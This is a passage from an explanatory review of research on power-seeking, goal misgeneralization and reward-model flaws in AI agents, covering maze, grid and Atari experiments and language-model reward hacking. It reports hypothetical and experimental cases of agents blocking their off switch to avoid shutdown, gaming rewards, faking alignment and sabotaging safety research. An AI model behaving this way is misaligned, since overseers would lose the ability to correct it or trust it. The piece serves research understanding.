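### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis has a gap. Even if power would help many agents reach their goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

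The robot's equivalent of a scruple is another term in the reward. A penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch would outweigh the gain of 0.07 from blocking it, although the designers would need a larger penalty if shutdown were more likely. The danger therefore depends on what else the agent values, which depends on its training.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They define the power an agent has in state s as

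Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward in that state, V*(s) is the largest return the agent could get from there, and E is the average over all the reward functions it might have. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of one random number. If it can instead move to any of three states and stay in the best one, its power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that, in this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. They inferred that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

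Thorstad objects that power in this sense is only the ability to reach one's goals, and an agent could use it to save the whales. He also describes a variation called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine of these states to choose from, the agent's power would be 0.9, so by the same reasoning most agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of available states is also a poor guide to whether it will avoid shutdown.

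His last objection is to the averaging. Most ways of arranging the rewards favour avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't pick an arrangement at random. Similarly, an ordinary upbringing isn't equally likely to produce someone who helps an old lady across the street and someone who robs her.

These are good objections to deriving a catastrophe from a count of possible goals. They don't affect the calculation about the switch, which uses one particular reward and no average. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He told GPT-4o, by now an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This suggests that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone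 describes it. An agent working through thousands of steps on its own would also have to recognise such a plan without being asked, and act accordingly.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) questions an earlier step in the argument. The claim that power serves nearly any goal requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor the main alternative supports the dangerous conclusion.

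### Bricks, beams and off switches

Fourie uses Aristotle to explain why such subgoals keep appearing. Aristotle held that some things are necessary only given an end. Someone who wants a house needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, though bricks have no natural tendency to become houses. An AI system, like a house, is an artefact, and its ends come from the people who train, deploy and use it. When they give it an end that takes a long time to reach in a world of scarce resources, collecting resources can become necessary even though nobody asked for it. Other goal-like behaviour is accidental. It arises when a training set, a user's request and some quirk of the computer system combine in a way that nobody planned, much as someone who goes to the market for vegetables may happen to meet a debtor who repays him.

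Fourie concludes that engineers can't remove instrumental goals as they would a bug, and should manage them by shaping the system's ends and surroundings. He suggests, among other things, shortening the planning horizon, and the off switch illustrates why that could work. If the robot's discount factor were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the two extra steps would reduce the parcel's value by 19%. That is more than the 10% risk of shutdown, so the robot would leave the switch alone. However, the parcel would be worth only 0.17 at the start, and an agent that discounts so steeply has little reason to take on long jobs, which are the ones people most want to hand over.

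Many of these subgoals, however, are useful rather than necessary. Nobody can build a brick house without bricks, but the robot would get its parcel nine times out of ten without touching the switch, so blocking the switch is only an advantage. This helps designers, who can outweigh an advantage with a penalty but can't do the same to a true necessity without giving up the end.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

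One might expect a competent agent to guard its final goal against change, which would also stop a subgoal from taking over. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers too. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. By the same logic, the office robot would never let itself come to value doorways, since it would then fetch fewer parcels.

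Bostrom lists exceptions, and one bears directly on drift. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its word may lose good deals, so it may make keeping its word a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which an agent gives itself a real desire for revenge so that its threats deter attackers. In both cases a competent agent deliberately turns a means into an end, because the means works only if the agent would stick to it after it stopped being useful.

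Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more sweeping challenge in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. They argue that she never fails to take the means required by a goal she has at the time, because nobody offered her cake on Monday while she still had the goal, and she no longer had it when she turned down the slice.

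A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied with a version of another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up something she needs to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that abandoning the goal doesn't make Marian fail at it while she still has it, because the failure comes only later, when she no longer has the goal.

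Much of the disagreement comes down to how an agent scores its future. Write u₀ for the goal it has now, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the goals it will have at later steps. It could add up either of these:

u₀(s₀) + u₀(s₁) + u₀(s₂) + …

u₀(s₀) + u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + …

Suppose the robot could swap its parcel goal for a goal of standing still, which would earn a reward of 1 per step. By the first sum, standing still is worth 0 because it brings no parcel, while keeping the goal is worth 0.84. By the second, with the usual discounting, standing still is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100, so the robot would make the swap at once. Southan replied in the discussion that the argument doesn't depend on any such formula and isn't a prediction about what agents will do. He also granted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental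 rationality.

The critic seems right about anyone who, like Marian, still cares about the wall when she decides. The return in reinforcement learning is also a sum of the first kind, with the same reward function applied at every step, so an agent that plans to maximise it will protect that goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a bias towards keeping one's desires even in agents whose desires are chosen at random. But Southan and colleagues point out that this argument assumes an agent judges its future by its present goal. Whether it does depends on how people built it, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. If they are right, a robot that came to value the doorway for its own sake and forgot the parcel would have made no mistake about means and ends.

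### Which faults competence removes

Pursuing a subgoal that hinders the final goal more than it helps is a planning error, and so is pursuing one that is no longer useful. An agent that reasons well, has accurate information and judges its future by a stable final goal will not make either error for long. Wentworth and Lorell explain why such an agent also takes care of whatever else its final goal depends on. The timing problem casts doubt on whether the final goal is stable, which weakens the guarantee that the agent will drop outdated subgoals.

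Making an agent more competent doesn't fix a subgoal that serves the wrong reward. It can make the harm worse, because a better planner is more likely to find its off switch and disable it. Omohundro and Bostrom are concerned with this problem. Thorstad disputes how extensive the harm would be, and Fourie suggests ways to contain it, but neither offers a way to get the reward right.

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the agent's final goals and subgoals are already distinct. Real agents get their goals from training, which rewards a useful means in the same episodes as the end it serves, so training may not separate the two.

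## The view that training turns means into ends

An agent can train on exactly the right reward and still learn to pursue something else. In a maze where every key opens a chest and only opened chests earn reward, an agent that habitually collects keys earns as much as one that understands what keys are for. If keys later become plentiful and chests scarce, the agent with the habit keeps collecting keys. This is goal misgeneralization, the same fault that sent the coin-collecting agent to the old spot. The agent's skills carry over to the new setting, but it pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified.

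*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with a misspecified reward and notes that one system can have both problems. Greater competence can make either problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world changes and one that predicts how much reward each outcome brings. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world may only make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

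### How training confuses the two

Many agents learn by a policy gradient method. The policy is a neural network whose weights, written θ, determine the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights for each action the agent took:

θ ← θ + η A ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, A is how much better things turned out than expected, and η is a small step size. The reward enters only through A. It determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and by how much, but the update doesn't record what the reward was for.

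Suppose the agent's pull towards a key is the sum of two weights. One applies to any key, and the other applies only when a chest still needs a key. If every key in training opens a chest, the two weights always apply together, and each successful trip adds the same amount to both. If both start at 0 and training stops when the pull reaches 1, each weight ends at 0.5. A surplus key then attracts the agent half as strongly as a useful one, although no surplus key has ever brought it any reward. If the network registers "this is a key" twice as strongly as "a chest needs this key", a surplus key attracts the agent 80% as strongly as a useful one. Real networks are far more complicated, but a similar imbalance is plausible in them too, because a key is easy to recognise on sight, whereas working out whether it is needed means comparing keys with chests.

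### The keys-and-chests experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this maze as a video game and gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. Their agent collected keys by touching them, and touching a chest used one key to open it. Opening a chest earned a reward, but collecting a key did not. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

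In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Half of those keys could never open anything, and fetching them delayed the reward. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, a detour of a hundred steps lowers the value of every remaining chest by about 10%. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Part of the gap may come from the mazes, which had fewer chests and so made them harder to find. The order of the agent's actions is therefore better evidence than its score.

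One can object that behaviour like this doesn't show what the agent wants. It might have learned "collect keys, and open chests along the way", or "collect every key, then open every chest". Langosco and colleagues accept that several objectives may fit the same behaviour, and their results show that it can be hard to assign an agent one goal. In CoinRun, the coin-collecting game mentioned earlier, they looked separately at the part of the network that picks actions and the part that estimates value. The first had learned to move right, and the second had learned to value the end of the level.

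The objection matters for prediction because the two readings of the key-collecting agent lead to different predictions about a maze in which the agent has to pass a chest to reach the last key, though they lead to the same prediction about surplus keys. On either reading, the agent still fails to do what its designers intended, because they get their chests late or not at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the term by behaviour alone, without requiring an inner desire. A model has misgeneralized if it could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal.

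### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues designed a game that gives an even clearer example of a subgoal that persists after it stops being useful. On a grid of 14 by 14 squares, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Collecting a shield earned no points. One set of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, so short that monsters were almost always present.

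The team then let these agents play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all five monsters and kept gathering shields, which left them with fewer apples. They gathered fewer shields than an agent that valued shields for their own sake would have, so their goal lay between the intended one and the fully mistaken one, roughly as one would expect from the two weights in the earlier example. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had already seen grids without monsters, and they played almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

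The reward was correct in both sets of episodes. The short episodes contained the information needed to learn the right goal, since the agents ate some apples and never got any reward for a shield. Shah and colleagues conclude that a correct specification isn't enough, because several goals can fit the same correct feedback.

Another of their examples suggests that a capable agent may not notice when a means stops working. An agent in a 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, so following the bot was an excellent means of earning reward. When the team replaced the bot with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and incurring penalties, even though its input included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

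These experiments are a few years old and used small networks in simple games, and researchers designed many of them to produce the failure. The experiments prove that goal misgeneralization can happen, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often it would happen in practice.

### What kind of goal the agent has learned

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what goes on inside such an agent, and they are easy to run together.

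Evan Hubinger and others gave the most demanding version of this view in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers, but a network could learn to run its own search, comparing plans against some internal objective. Hubinger and others call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that the network's objective matches the one it was trained on. A mesa-optimizer in the key maze would look through possible routes and choose the one with the most keys.

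A simple attraction to keys would be enough to explain the experiments. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent can misgeneralize without any internal search for plans, and that their results don't demonstrate one. The distinction affects how much harm to expect. An attraction to keys leads to wasted steps, whereas a system that searches for plans could find ways of getting keys that it never tried in training.

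In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power came up earlier, questions the common assumption that a trained agent wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, it would rather be rewarded without eating pizza than eat pizza unrewarded. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't typically produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent's goals come from those computations. If he is right, it is unsurprising that an agent trained to open chests is drawn to keys, and designers should ask which computations their training strengthens before they ask whether the reward function describes a perfect world.

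Turner later added a note limiting the argument to policy gradient methods that use no model of the world. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with one of these methods. A commenter on Turner's later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objected that other systems do maximise reward directly, citing AIXI (an idealised agent that no computer could run) and tree search (which looks ahead through possible moves). Game-playing systems like AlphaGo combine search with learned habits, and the commenter expected advanced AI to develop in that direction. Turner agreed with several of these points, and had already granted that AIXI would maximise reward in theory.

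Sutton's OaK design is on the commenter's side of this distinction, since its planner chooses by predicted reward. But the agent learns its predictions from experience. If every doorway it has seen led to a parcel, it may predict a parcel behind a doorway that doesn't lead to one.

The third account concerns agents that start with the right goal and then change. Dan Hendrycks and others call this intrinsification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), meaning that an agent comes to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. They suggest that an AI may come to seek out conditions that regularly coincide with its success, even though those conditions were never its aim.

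People want money for what it buys, but some end up wanting it for itself. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlast their original purpose, such as a former sailor's longing for the sea. Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel with evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They also note, drawing on earlier research, that an agent with limited experience or computation will often earn more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. This makes the problem harder to avoid, because valuing the means for itself can be an advantage as long as pursuing it still leads to the true reward.

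The human parallels show that intrinsification is possible in one kind of learner, but whether it would last in an AI depends on how the AI learns. Suppose the office robot's attraction to the door moves a tenth of the way each morning towards 1 if it finds the parcel there and towards 0 if it doesn't. After years of parcels behind the door, the attraction is close to 1. If the parcels stop, it falls below a half within seven mornings and below a tenth within 22. The attraction can survive only if something protects it. For example, the robot might have stopped learning, or it might reward itself for reaching the door. Allport thought that human motives outlive their original support, but the experiments described so far don't test whether artificial ones would.

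### Varied training and its limits

The obvious remedy, which often works, is to train the agent in settings where pursuing the means doesn't achieve the end. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and the agent ignored it far less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their original agent, which had only seen the coin at the very end of levels, scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. When they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, their agent learned to find it anywhere.

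A small amount of variety in training can also fail. Suppose the parcel lies beyond the door on 99 training mornings in 100, and four steps away in the robot's own room on the remaining morning. A robot that always goes through the door earns 0.84 on each of the 99 mornings and nothing on that one morning, when a perfect robot would earn 0.97. Its average shortfall is just under 0.01, so it passes if training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best. If parcels then start to arrive in its own room every day, it earns nothing.

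Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds a policy whose average return is within some tolerance of the best possible. If the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that tolerance, some policy passes training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly afterwards. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to find such a policy.

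Their alternative is to train on whichever levels the agent handles worst. They measure this by regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

The robot that goes to the door has a regret of 0 on ordinary mornings and 0.97 on odd mornings. A training program that selects for high regret would therefore give it almost only odd mornings until it learned to go to the parcel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst regret is within a small tolerance of the minimum, its return will also be within that tolerance of the best return, however the mix of levels changes later.

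They tested both methods on a new version of keys and chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent could open at most three chests in either. With ordinary random sampling, the agent pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests, compared with the 2% that helped in CoinRun. The strongest regret-based method worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 was like this.

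That method, however, used a program that solved each maze exactly to find the best possible return. Outside a toy maze, designers have to estimate that return, and the team also tried a realistic estimate, the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret is 0 when the true figure is 2. With this estimate, the method did worse than random sampling on keys and chests.

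The proof also assumes that designers can train on the levels that matter and that the reward is correct there. Neither is certain in the real world, where many conditions stay fixed throughout training without anyone thinking to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings with friends. When the user asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant argues for the restaurant, and varying the restaurants in training wouldn't have prevented this.

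### Whether continued learning puts it right

If designers can't foresee every change, they might let the agent learn from changes as they come. This is Sutton's approach. Its appeal is that an agent that keeps learning should stop pursuing a goal that no longer leads to reward, like the robot whose attraction to the door fades within weeks.

Shah and colleagues tried this with an agent that earned a point for each tree it chopped down, in a world that never reset. The grid held up to ten trees, and new ones grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, getting faster at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good enough to fell every tree, it did so in most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in. A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually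 the agent learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and both the trees and its reward recovered.

Continued learning corrected the goal, but only after the collapse. When the team set the chance of regrowth from bare ground to zero, the agent destroyed the trees and never recovered, because the feedback that would have corrected its goal needed trees to exist.

Language-model agents can already take steps of this kind. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but not an email that an agent has already sent or a payment it has already made. Learning from such a mistake can prevent harm only to later recipients.

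The correction can also fail in less dramatic ways. An agent that keeps to its usual route learns little about the alternatives, as option-critic showed, so the robot may never find the parcels that now arrive behind a desk. Someone also has to keep supplying the correct reward after training ends, which is easy in a game but hard in an office. Finally, Hendrycks and others point out that intrinsification can happen only in agents that keep adapting, so an agent that can unlearn an outdated goal can also acquire a new one that nobody intended.

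### Language models that learned to cheat

An early hint that language models behave similarly came from Gopher, a 2021 model. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten worked examples, each showing a computer asking for the values of two unknowns and then solving an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still responded "What's 6?" because a question had come before every correct answer in the examples.

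More recently, researchers have tested whether reward hacking, or cheating that is rewarded in training, spreads to settings where it isn't rewarded. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training runs that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, it pretended to share its trainers' aims in half its responses on one test, and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a related result by Taylor and others from the same year, in which models trained on harmless cheats in tasks like poetry went on to fantasise about setting up dictatorships.

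*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) ties the change more closely to reward hacking. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack its reward, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The same experiments tested inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the hack as acceptable. Models trained this way scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked.

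This is some of the best evidence that reward doesn't determine what an agent learns. In MacDiarmid's experiments, inoculated models cheated as often as the others and earned reward for the same acts, yet changing the instructions was enough to change what they carried over to other situations. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes that the model infers from its training what kind of character it is playing. On this account, cheating suggests a bad character when it goes against instructions but not when it is permitted.

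A model's stated beliefs about cheating seem to matter less. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief far more often than before, even under hostile questioning, and described its own hacks more favourably, but the misalignment still spread.

The size of the effect varies with the set-up. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for it outside Anthropic's own training environments. A reader of their post pointed out that misalignment was low on all but one test, and that a prompt asking the model to hack produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The margins of error were wide. Safety tests for agents may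 not settle such disagreements soon, since most of the forty benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed focus on external dangers, such as malicious instructions, and few examine goals that arise within the agent.

The spread of cheating differs from the behaviour in the key maze. The maze agent kept doing what had been useful, whereas the language models sabotaged research even though sabotage had never been a step towards their reward. A general disposition had spread, rather than a means becoming an end. The fault also had a different origin, because the maze rewarded opening chests, which was exactly what its designers wanted, while the coding tasks rewarded passing tests, which a model could do without writing the intended program.

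## The view that the reward itself already departs from what designers intend

Tests are an imperfect measure of whether a program works, but nobody can write even an imperfect test for whether advice was wise or a robot was polite. For tasks like these, designers often ask people to judge samples of an agent's behaviour and train a second model to turn the judgements into a reward. According to the fourth view, this process builds people's own subgoals into the reward before the agent has set any.

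If that is right, the safeguards described so far protect a reward that already departs from what designers intend. Sutton's planner leaves out the stopping bonus and keeps the reward, so it also keeps any subgoal hidden in the reward. A competent agent drops a subgoal that no longer helps it earn reward, but it has no reason to drop one that is itself rewarded.

### From choices to a reward

Paul Christiano and others popularised the usual method, reward modelling, in 2017. People watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score each moment so that preferred clips tend to have higher totals. The agent then trains to maximise those scores.

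The link between numbers and choices is a formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, the chance that a person prefers clip A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A clip with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance, and a clip with a lead of 2 has an 88% chance. Training fits the totals to people's choices, so if people pick clip A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit makes A's total 1 higher than B's.

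In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used the method to teach agents nine video games without showing them the score. The annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and could choose one, call a tie, or reject the pair as impossible to compare. The agent kept training between batches of comparisons, so the annotator also judged its newer behaviour. A full run used 6,800 comparisons. The agents first imitated expert players, then trained with the learned reward. They beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and played better than humans in two. Reward modelling can therefore work well, and Van Roy (2025) adds in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that it often does better than writing a reward by hand.

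### Why people reward the doorway

The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. In two clips, the robot never reaches the treasure, so it gets no reward in either, and the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Real people would choose the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure.

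The same thing would happen with the office robot. Suppose one clip ends with the robot in the doorway, another ends with it in a far corner, and both earn 0 under the designers' reward. If people choose the doorway clip 73 times out of 100, the reward model will give it one point more than the other. Their choice is sensible because a robot in the doorway is closer to the parcel, but the formula mistakenly counts a prediction of future reward as reward earned during the clip.

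Designers can make this mistake without any reward model. An agent rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal. People who train an agent directly make the same mistake. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and others, who found that people often use feedback to indicate how good an action is compared with the best one available. If the agent treats that feedback as reward, it can learn to stay in places that are worth nothing.

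To prove something about this, one needs a description of how people actually choose. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

They call this the bootstrapped return. Leaving aside discounting, it has the same form as Sutton's subtask total without the bonus.

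Suppose people choose in this way but the designers fit the ordinary formula, which has no term for value. Marklund and colleagues prove (their Theorem 2) that the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, provided that each comparison is between two single moves from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the data are unlimited. The reward at the starting state appears in both scores and cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two states where the moves end. Designers who fit the ordinary formula therefore attribute this difference in value to reward. With longer clips, the learned reward would be a blend of reward and value.

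More data doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited amount.

### Three states and a small mistake

Marklund and colleagues showed, using a world with only three states, that such a reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. The reward may seem harmless, or even useful, because it encourages the agent to do the task as a person would.

In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which has a large reward M. After the terminal state, it returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step.

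Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 19 in 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. The lowest is −1 per step, which an agent earns if it stays in the instrumental state once it gets there.

Suppose a designer gives the instrumental state a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1, because the agent has to pass through it, and leaves the other two rewards unchanged. Under the proxy, each full round earns 21 in 52 steps, or 0.40 per step, whereas staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

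In the doorway example, the designers rewarded the robot for standing in a place that carried no penalty. Here the agent ends up in the one place its designers wanted it to leave as quickly as possible.

Conflation has an exact definition. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V* if, for some positive number c and some number k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

The degree of conflation β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which policy earns the most on average. V* measures how much more reward follows from a state than the agent would collect at its average rate. Only differences in value matter, so the value of the common state can be set to 0. For M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the figures are as follows:

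| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.3 | 0.9 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.6 | 20.0 |

The instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is almost as high as the terminal state's because the long wait is over and the big reward is one move away. A blend with 10% value raises its reward from -1 to 0.9, more than the 0.40 per step the agent would get for doing the job. The agent gets stuck once β passes about 7%.

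Marklund and colleagues prove that no degree of conflation is safe in every version of this world (Theorem 1). However small β is, the agent ends up in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M at 2,000 and ε at 1/50, a β of about 2% is enough.

Theorem 3 combines the two results. If people choose by bootstrapped return and compare only single moves, the proxy is pure value, so β is 1. The agent then gets stuck whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/50 this threshold is 1.02, so the agent gets stuck in nearly every version where the terminal reward is worth reaching.

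### When conflation does serious damage

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the other two rewards are correct, the agent stays in the instrumental state only if its proxy reward there is greater than εM/(1 + ε). With M = 20 and ε = 1/50, the threshold is 0.39. With ε = 1/15, it is 1.25, so the designer's value of 1 would not have made the agent stay. If the agent could leave the common state at once, the threshold would be 10, half the terminal reward.

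Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. First, the states with high reward must be hard to revisit. Second, some states with high value but well-below-average reward must be easy to revisit or stay in. A chess program that earned a little reward for castling would not meet the second condition, because a player can castle only once in a game. The program might make a bad move to get the reward, but it couldn't keep collecting it.

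The agent must also give enough weight to distant rewards. Suppose ε = 1/50, the proxy reward is 1, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Staying in the instrumental state is then worth 100 under the proxy, while moving on and repeating the round is worth about 60. If the factor is 0.9, staying is worth 10 and moving on is worth about 22, so the agent goes to the terminal state. Fourie's suggestion of shortening an agent's planning horizon would therefore help here too, with the same drawback for long jobs.

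A more realistic example in the paper is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the standard treatment, a patient resists an urge, such as to wash their hands, for a minute and then for longer and longer periods. Designers train a reward model on choices between transcripts of professional sessions, and it learns to reward one-minute successes because they are a step towards a cure. A cured patient stops coming and brings the AI no more reward, so the AI can earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

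Marklund and colleagues accept that a decent company would notice this and fix it. They worry that the AI would then settle on the next subgoal, which would need its own fix.

Their other example reverses the usual worry that an agent will resist being switched off. The robot blocked its off switch because it couldn't fetch parcels while it was off. Suppose instead that people want an agent to shut itself down, and that their choices teach the reward model to reward steps towards shutdown. The agent can then earn more reward by endlessly preparing to shut down than by shutting down.

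These are thought experiments. The theorems about getting stuck cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They expect the problem to be broader but leave the proof to future work.

### The agent at the top of the ladder

The Atari experiments come closest to a real case. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a learned reward, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game meets both of their conditions. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for doing so only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

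Van Roy credits this example to Christiano's 2017 experiments. That seems to be a mistake, because Montezuma's Revenge was one of three games that Ibarz and colleagues added to those used in earlier work.

It is less clear that human anticipation caused the failure. Ibarz and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a simulated annotator, a program that chose whichever clip earned more of the game's real score and could not anticipate anything. They told their human annotators, who were contractors, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, which should discourage conflation. If the ladder agent came from a run with simulated choices, its reward model must have gone wrong in another way. The preferred clip may show the climb as well as the prize, and because the model learns only which clip was preferred, it has to infer which of the 25 steps deserved the credit.

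That possibility is bad news for designers, because a means could then end up in the reward even if annotators never looked ahead.

A second game shows why diagnosis is difficult. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting predicted reward but no points. Marklund and colleagues think the reward model had come to reward near misses, because the agent sometimes jumped and just missed the suspect. They count this as a separate fault from getting stuck at a subgoal, though the two look alike.

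### Paying a language model for its reasoning

Language models that solve problems in writing offer a newer test. The simplest reward for such a model is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A process reward model instead scores every step of the reasoning, so the language model learns from each one. But a step is usually a means to an answer, and this method rewards the step itself.

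In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on a large set of solutions whose steps people had marked as correct or incorrect, then used it to train small Qwen2.5 math models. With the standard method, which adds up the scores of all later steps, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model had learned to produce general thinking about the problem without solving it. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before this training.

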